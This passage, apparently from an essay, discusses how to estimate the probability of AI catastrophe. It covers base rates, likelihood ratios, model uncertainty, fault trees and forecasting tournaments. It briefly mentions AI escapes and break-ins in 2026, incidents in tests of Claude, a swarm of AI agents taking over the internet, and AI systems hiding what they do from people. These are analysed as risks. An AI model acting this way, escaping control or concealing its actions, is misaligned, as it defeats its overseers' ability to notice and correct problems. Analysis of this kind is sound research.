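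The dispute over selection effects matters mainly for records of extinction and near-extinction. Ćirković and colleagues say the bias applies only to hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors and whose frequency is estimated mainly from traces on Earth. Their examples include asteroids and giant eruptions, though they note that astronomers now rely more on searching for asteroids than on counting craters.

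Nuclear war is a less clear case, because a war during the Cold War might have killed many of the people who would later have studied the risk, but probably not all of them. If such a war had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, the factor would be only 1.06.

Ordinary escapes are unaffected, because a laboratory infection, a computer worm or an AI agent's break-in leaves plenty of people alive to record it. Under-reporting distorts those records far more.

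## How should a base rate be combined with evidence about AI itself?

Base rates leave out most of what people know about AI, so a forecaster has to adjust them for evidence about AI itself. The calculation is simplest with odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if a catastrophe is coming})}{P(\text{evidence, if it is not})}$$

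Suppose a finding about AI is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of ten. For a base rate of 4%, the odds are 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. Multiplying by ten gives 0.42, which converts to a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 29%. The same finding raises a base rate of 0.03% to only 0.3%. The 4% and 0.03% base rates are Freitas-Groff's arithmetic and geometric averages, respectively, of the same past cases.

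| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.03% | Starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.045% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 29% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 98% |

Alarming evidence can still have a likelihood ratio close to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that escapes like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if developers will eventually solve the problem. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 4% probability of catastrophe to 5.9%. If escapes raise the probability, a year without them must lower it. On the same assumptions, such a year would have had a ratio of 10% to 40%, or one quarter, and would have lowered the probability from 4% to 1%.

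We can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent of each other, both assuming a catastrophe is coming and assuming it is not. The four Claude incidents came from tests built by one supplier, so multiplying four ratios would exaggerate the incidents' weight as evidence.

### Counting a feature twice

A common mistake is to count a feature of AI twice, first by choosing a reference class because of it and then by raising the estimate because of it. In another invented example, 100 past technologies had the following record.

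| Technology | Caused a disaster | Did not | Disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Does not copy itself | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| All | 8 | 92 | 8% |

A forecaster who knows that AI can copy itself could either start from the 20% rate for self-copying technologies or start from the overall 8% rate and update it for self-copying. Half of the disastrous technologies copied themselves, compared with 17% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.9 and the updated rate is also 20%. Applying that ratio to the 20% rate gives 42%, which is wrong because it counts self-copying twice.

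Freitas-Groff's 4% estimate gives the most weight to what more capable species did to others, so it already reflects the worry that AI will be more capable than people. Raising the estimate because AI may outthink us would count that worry twice. Evidence about whether developers can control their models is mostly new information. Sceptics can also double-count, by starting from a class of feared inventions that proved harmless and then lowering the estimate because past fears proved wrong.

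### When a calculation can override the record

A good model of a specific case sometimes justifies ignoring the base rate almost entirely. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The Jeffreys prior for threatening inventions, applied literally, would have given a chance of several per cent. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether nuclear reactions in the air could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and concluded that they could not. The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

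Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report on the calculations, which found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, losses were only about 1.6 times gains at very high temperatures, under assumptions that deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. The report still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. A 1979 study at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

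The same project was much worse at predicting the size of the explosion. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* records that six days before the test, the most probable yield was estimated at 4,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was about 21,000 tons. This error did not undermine the ignition calculation, which did not depend on the yield and needed only to show that losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

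The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 shows how an incomplete model can produce a badly wrong prediction. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had neglected reactions involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the designers understood the relevant theory and knew that the stakes were high.

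Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts how NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the Space Shuttle's risk of catastrophic failure. Managers told the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster that they aimed for 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, or one in 68, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers were right, but about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

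Even the first loss was strong evidence for the engineers' estimate. Challenger was destroyed on the programme's 25th mission, and a first loss on that mission was nearly 800 times more likely at the engineers' rate than at the managers'. Someone who had given the engineers only a 1% chance of being right should have raised it to about 89% after the accident.

These cases suggest that a calculation should override a base rate when it rests on well-tested theory and its conclusion survives large errors in its inputs. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* asks people who warn about AI to show the discipline of the Trinity physicists. Its example is a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.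 The demand for evidence is fair, and that warning can be checked soon. But the physicists could settle their question because they had a theory of how nuclei react. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave, so neither a warning nor a reassurance about them can override a base rate as the ignition calculation did.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues provide a formula for deciding how much to trust such an argument. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

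$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report estimates only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the report's estimate hardly affects the total.

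A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide mistakes into three kinds. A theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. A model can omit something, as at Castle Bravo. A calculation can contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric.

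They apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to bound. The safety case did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies without allowing for the fact that only survivors can make such observations. Two researchers noticed and corrected this after the collider had run for five years, and they put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

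*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at the European laboratory CERN spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No argument is reliable enough to justify acting on a number that small, but several independent arguments can reduce the risk of error. CERN's physicists first argued that any black holes would evaporate. If some did not, cosmic rays would also be making them in nature, without harming the Earth. Black holes from the collider could be more dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics suggests they could not. Finally, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist.

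The hardest term to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A base rate is a natural estimate for it, because if a detailed argument about AI turns out to be worthless, a forecaster is left with the record of similar cases. The figures below are invented, apart from the two base rates.

| Argument | Its estimate | Chance it is sound | Result with 0.03% base rate | Result with 4% base rate |
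|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 1 in a million | 90% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| Alarming | 50% | 20% | 10% | 13% |

The base rate changes the result of the reassuring argument by more than a hundredfold but barely changes the result of the alarming one. Someone who gives a serious argument for catastrophe even a 20% chance of being right can't use a low base rate to justify a very low estimate. Someone who relies on the base rate therefore has to explain why the argument's chance of being right is lower than 20%.

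*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* includes this kind of weighting in an interactive program. Users enter probabilities for a chain of events leading to catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give this inside view relative to outside views. The median risk among the expert estimates supplied with the program is 9.15%. Giving that figure three times the weight of a base rate produces a combined risk of 6.9% if the base rate is 0.03%, and 7.9% if it is 4%. The weights are personal judgements, and the article says that merging the inside and outside views in any deep way seems almost impossible.

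### Fault trees and event trees for AI

Reactor engineers calculate accident risks with two kinds of diagram, and researchers have adapted both for AI. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forwards, splitting at each safeguard into one branch where it succeeds and one where it fails.

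The chain in the interactive program comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which considers the risk up to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, an 80% chance of strong incentives to do so, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones. He gave a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in ways that caused great damage, for example more than $1 trillion. Multiplying these gives 14%. Adding the steps in which the systems permanently disempower humanity reduced the total to about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10%.

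In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) note that Barrett and Baum, who also worked on the model of inadvertent nuclear war, used fault and event trees to study an AI takeover. Koessler and Schuett think these diagrams may be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe could arise from interactions between technology, companies and politics as well as from component failures.

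*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to identify what AI risk models still lack. Most of these models treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Tracking these links soon becomes difficult as inputs are added, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45.

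Ignoring the links between steps can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 4.7%. Now suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each step has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but if the steps are otherwise independent, the chance of catastrophe is 27%.

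Models also leave out routes that nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. This holds if the probabilities for the listed routes are accurate. If forecasters overestimate those probabilities, the total can be too high even though the list is incomplete.

Checking the results is a bigger difficulty. No AI catastrophe has happened that could be used to test a model of one, whereas flood models can be tested against records of past floods. The workshop's participants suggested varying each input to see whether the answer changes, and building several models with different assumptions. Weather forecasters average several models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, but AI risk models have no track record to weight them by. Using language models to supply the missing probabilities adds another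 problem, because the assessment would then depend partly on the systems being assessed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models with different estimates of the total risk can still be useful if the same precaution would help most in each of them. Identifying such a precaution seems a more realistic aim for now than reliably estimating the probability of catastrophe.

### Averaging estimates that disagree

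When estimates differ by factors of hundreds, the result can depend heavily on how they are averaged. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps in a version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control system. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one randomly picked a person's answer separately for each step, then multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and about half were below 3%.

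The figure is low because a single low estimate makes the whole product small, however high the others are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. Bates argues that people overlook this when they reason about a chain of uncertain steps, and that we therefore probably live in a world where the risk is low.

That is a reasonable description of the simulated results, but 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe. The simulation picks each answer independently, so the arithmetic mean of the products must be about the same as the product of the averages, 18.7%. The simulation shows how the risk is spread across the simulated worlds, but it does not lower the overall risk. About 5% of those worlds had a risk of 50% or more, which keeps the mean high.

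The arithmetic mean is the right one here, as it was for Freitas-Groff's reference classes. If the true risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.1%, catastrophe would follow about 15% of the time. The geometric mean is 1.7%, and anyone who took bets on catastrophe at those odds would lose heavily. Averaging probabilities of catastrophe also avoids the problem in an analogy Bates borrows, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average of five billion is a poor guide to whether we should see any civilisations, but a probability of catastrophe is already the chance of a yes-or-no outcome.

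A geometric mean does make sense when several forecasters have the same information and differ only by random errors, but it is better to apply it to odds than to probabilities. The geometric mean of 30% and 0.1% and that of the corresponding chances of safety, 70% and 99.9%, add up to only 85%, when they should total 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem and gives a risk of 2.0%.

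Bates's survey probably doesn't fit that case, because the respondents seem to disagree about how AI works, not just make random errors. Mixing different respondents' answers may also have broken up consistent views. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%, somewhat above the product of the averages. The respondents were also volunteers from a community that worries about AI. The most useful result may be that their answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system did much to distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones, which suggests that more evidence on that question would be valuable.

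### What forecasters concluded

The largest attempt to get people to combine all this evidence was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two) wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI.

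| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups used past cases but weighted them differently. Sceptical forecasters cited the poor record of predictions about advanced AI and the difficulty of killing millions of people in remote places. Others pointed to how quickly AI had recently improved. *A Model-based Approach* suggests that many superforecasters also distrusted the case for catastrophe because long, abstract arguments often fail for reasons nobody spots in advance. This failure rate is a base rate for arguments, and it justifies giving the case for catastrophe less weight in the formula of Ord and colleagues, though nobody has measured it.

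Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments. A comment on that page notes that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is concerned about such risks, so the experts may not have been typical of their fields.

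Another comment describes how wording also affected estimates in a survey of the public. People gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because they were more used to probabilities or already had considered views. If so, the effect is a stronger reason to distrust polls of the public than to distrust the tournament.

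The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The institute reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If both groups had started from the same prior, the worried group would have had to treat the evidence as about 200 times stronger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that many of the disagreements came from broader differences in worldview. The two groups' forecasts were closer over long periods, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

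By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, though, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, while experts had assigned 24.6%.

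This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It is a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts of catastrophe, because AI could progress rapidly without causing one. Based on their own answers, if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, they should raise their extinction estimate about fourfold, which would still leave it well below the experts'.

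Some recent estimates are much higher. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Raising a base rate of 4% to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, while raising one of 0.03% to 10% requires a ratio of about 370. The required ratios are even higher for Hubinger's estimate, because it covers ten years and those base rates cover fifty. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel gave only a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

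The optimists in the same article cite a base rate of their own. They argue that predicted disasters involving nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug mostly failed to happen because people noticed problems and fixed them. That record is encouraging where problems appear gradually, but less so if an AI system hides what it is doing, since people can't fix a problem they haven't noticed.

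### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which of these forecasters to trust about very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. The first forecaster is better, but would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing it under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. This is because their methods differ only for the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%, and luck on the other events hides the difference.

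The argument is right about ordinary track records, but the huge numbers depend on how the test is set up. If both people forecast the same events, their scores on the other 99% are identical and cancel out, so around 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A simpler check is to collect 300 unrelated events that a forecaster rated at 1% each. If that rating were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. The same test of a 1 in 10,000 rating would take about 30,000 events.

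Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a forecaster who passed this test on bank failures or volcanic eruptions might still be wrong about AI. They compare trusting such a forecaster on AI to trusting an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. This objection is stronger than the one about scoring, because more data on other subjects can't resolve it.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has reason to choose a high one. But they acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. When most of the range is very low and a small part is high, the mean is well above the typical value. For someone that uncertain, the mean is the correct probability,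 for the same reason that the arithmetic mean was the better summary of Bates's simulations.

A reader commenting on the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The reader accepts their advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asks that the policies also help if the risk is high.

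Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who dismiss the risk, because ignoring a real risk would do far more harm than investigating a false one. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger in cold weather also lacked large trials, and they were right. Price suggests the safety of commercial flights, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. This argument supports taking even a small probability seriously, but it doesn't establish what that probability is. Price says the argument doesn't extend to every imaginable disaster because the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those estimates.
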